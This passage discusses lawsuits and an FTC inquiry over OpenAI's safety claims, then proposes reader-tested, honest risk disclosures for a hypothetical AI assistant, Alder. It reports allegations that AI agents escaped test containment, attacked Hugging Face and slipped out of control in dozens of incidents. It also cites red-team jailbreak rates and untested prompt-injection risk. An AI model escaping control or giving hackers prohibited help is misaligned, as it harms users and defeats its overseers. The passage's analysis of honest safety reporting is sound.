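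The states allege that ChatGPT gave ordinary users dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some people to hurt themselves. Most of the alleged harm did not involve jailbreaks. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. If a court accepts that theory, a company that says "we test our models extensively" could be liable for giving the impression that its testing is adequate, even if it did run many tests.

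*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious risks. Arkansas is asking for fines of $10,000 per violation, doubled if the victim was older or disabled. It has also asked the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work.

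OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to the company, users under 18 need a parent's permission, and the version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce their exposure to content such as self-harm and violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI also wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

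The careful wording "designed to reduce exposure" describes what the safeguards are for, not how well they work. A parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT would learn more from a failure rate and a date. The date could also matter in court. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

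California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is closer to a robustness claim because it concerns statements about safeguards. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it closely monitored its experimental models and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, those assurances were misleading because OpenAI had failed to follow its own policies and ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face in July.

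Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident over the same period, people who saw the larger one would have good reason to feel deceived. But OpenAI might have investigated more cases after its public report, or used a broader definition with the state, so a court will need to know how it counted.

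OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI describes its response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. Other laboratories' difficulties are relevant to whether OpenAI was careless, but they don't refute the allegation that it misled the public, because a company can describe a common problem inaccurately.

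The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it had also opened an investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. An unnamed source told Curi that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

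An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concern potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but the agency declined further comment. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, but it doesn't establish that the agency is investigating false safety claims. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, so they don't mean that either company broke the law.

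Such an inquiry can also request advertisements, disclosures about risks, and any research into how well consumers understood the company's products. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI asked for all three, according to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a note from the law firm FKKS. A company that has never tested its wording on customers would have no such research to provide.

### Testing the wording on readers

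EU law requires medicine makers to do this kind of research. The leaflet in a medicine's box must reflect consultations with the kind of patients who will use it. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) describes a way to meet that requirement.

The maker tries the leaflet on three to six people, fixes the obvious problems, and then interviews 20 people in two rounds of ten. The interviewer asks about the points that matter most for safety, such as what to do after missing a dose, and participants have to find the answer in the leaflet and explain it in their own words. To pass, 90% of people must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, 16 of the 20 must succeed on each question, with no averaging across questions.

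Alder's company could use the same procedure, with questions about what can go wrong, how often, and what to do. This goes further than the back-translation check because it has a pass mark and tests whether people know how to act. But 16 out of 20 is a modest standard. Even if only 60% of readers understood a point, a sample of 20 would reach the pass mark about 5% of the time, and each retest after a small change would give the company another chance to pass by luck. People in an interview also read more carefully than someone hurrying through a sign-up page, so the company should show them the sentence on a realistic screen and ask the questions afterwards.

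Suppose the company's first draft is "Alder's safeguards failed about 4 times in every 1,000", and four of the first ten readers think it means Alder will mishandle 4 in every 1,000 of their own requests. The company needs to state in the sentence who made the attempts and what they wanted.

### The user's version

After that correction, the screen where people connect their accounts could say this:

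> When our testers posed as hackers in October 2026, Alder gave them prohibited help in about 4 in every 1,000 attempts (0.4%), and a hacker who keeps trying has a better chance. We have not tested whether a malicious email or web page could trick Alder into misusing accounts you connect, so connect only what it needs, set a low spending limit and approve each payment yourself. [Read the full claim]

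The company might be tempted to use a slogan instead, such as "Alder blocks 99.6% of attacks." Its lawyers might prefer a blanket disclaimer: "Alder can make mistakes. No AI system is completely secure. Use it at your own risk." A reader who saw only one of the three might answer the same questions like this:

| Question | Slogan | Disclaimer | User's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can hackers get help from Alder? | "Hardly ever." | "Maybe." | "Yes. About 4 in every 1,000 attempts worked in a test, and more tries help." |
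| Could a malicious email make it misuse my card? | "Very unlikely." | "Maybe." | "The company hasn't tested that." |
| How old is this information? | "No idea." | "No idea." | "It's from October 2026." |
| What should I do before connecting my card? | "Nothing." | "Be careful, I suppose." | "Set a low limit and approve each payment." |

These are guesses, which the company would have to check with real readers. The second answer for the slogan is the most dangerous. In the test, 99.6% of attempts did fail, but a person about to connect a payment card will think of attacks on their own account. The company has no evidence about such attacks, so it would have no reasonable basis for the meaning that matters most to its customers.

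The disclaimer contains no facts about Alder and no specific advice. Putting it under the slogan wouldn't help much, because most readers would still remember the 99.6%.

The user's version omits the 20 experts, because "no universal jailbreak" would reassure users about something they aren't deciding. It gives no range around the 4 in 1,000 because a user would take the same precautions at 1 in 1,000 or 8 in 1,000, although including a range would probably reduce trust only slightly. It also omits that the company tested only English, which the assistant's maker should add if many of its users write in other languages.

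The second sentence of the statement to customers should change as soon as better information is available. If the assistant's maker tests 200 malicious emails and 6 succeed, the maker should report that result and explain that it comes from a test of the assistant, not of Alder alone. The maker should then put the malicious emails first, because they are the bigger danger to the reader.

If the company publishes the honest version, it may lose some customers to a rival that publishes no figures. It can remind readers that testers have broken other models too, but it shouldn't move the warning to the terms of service, which few people read before connecting a card.
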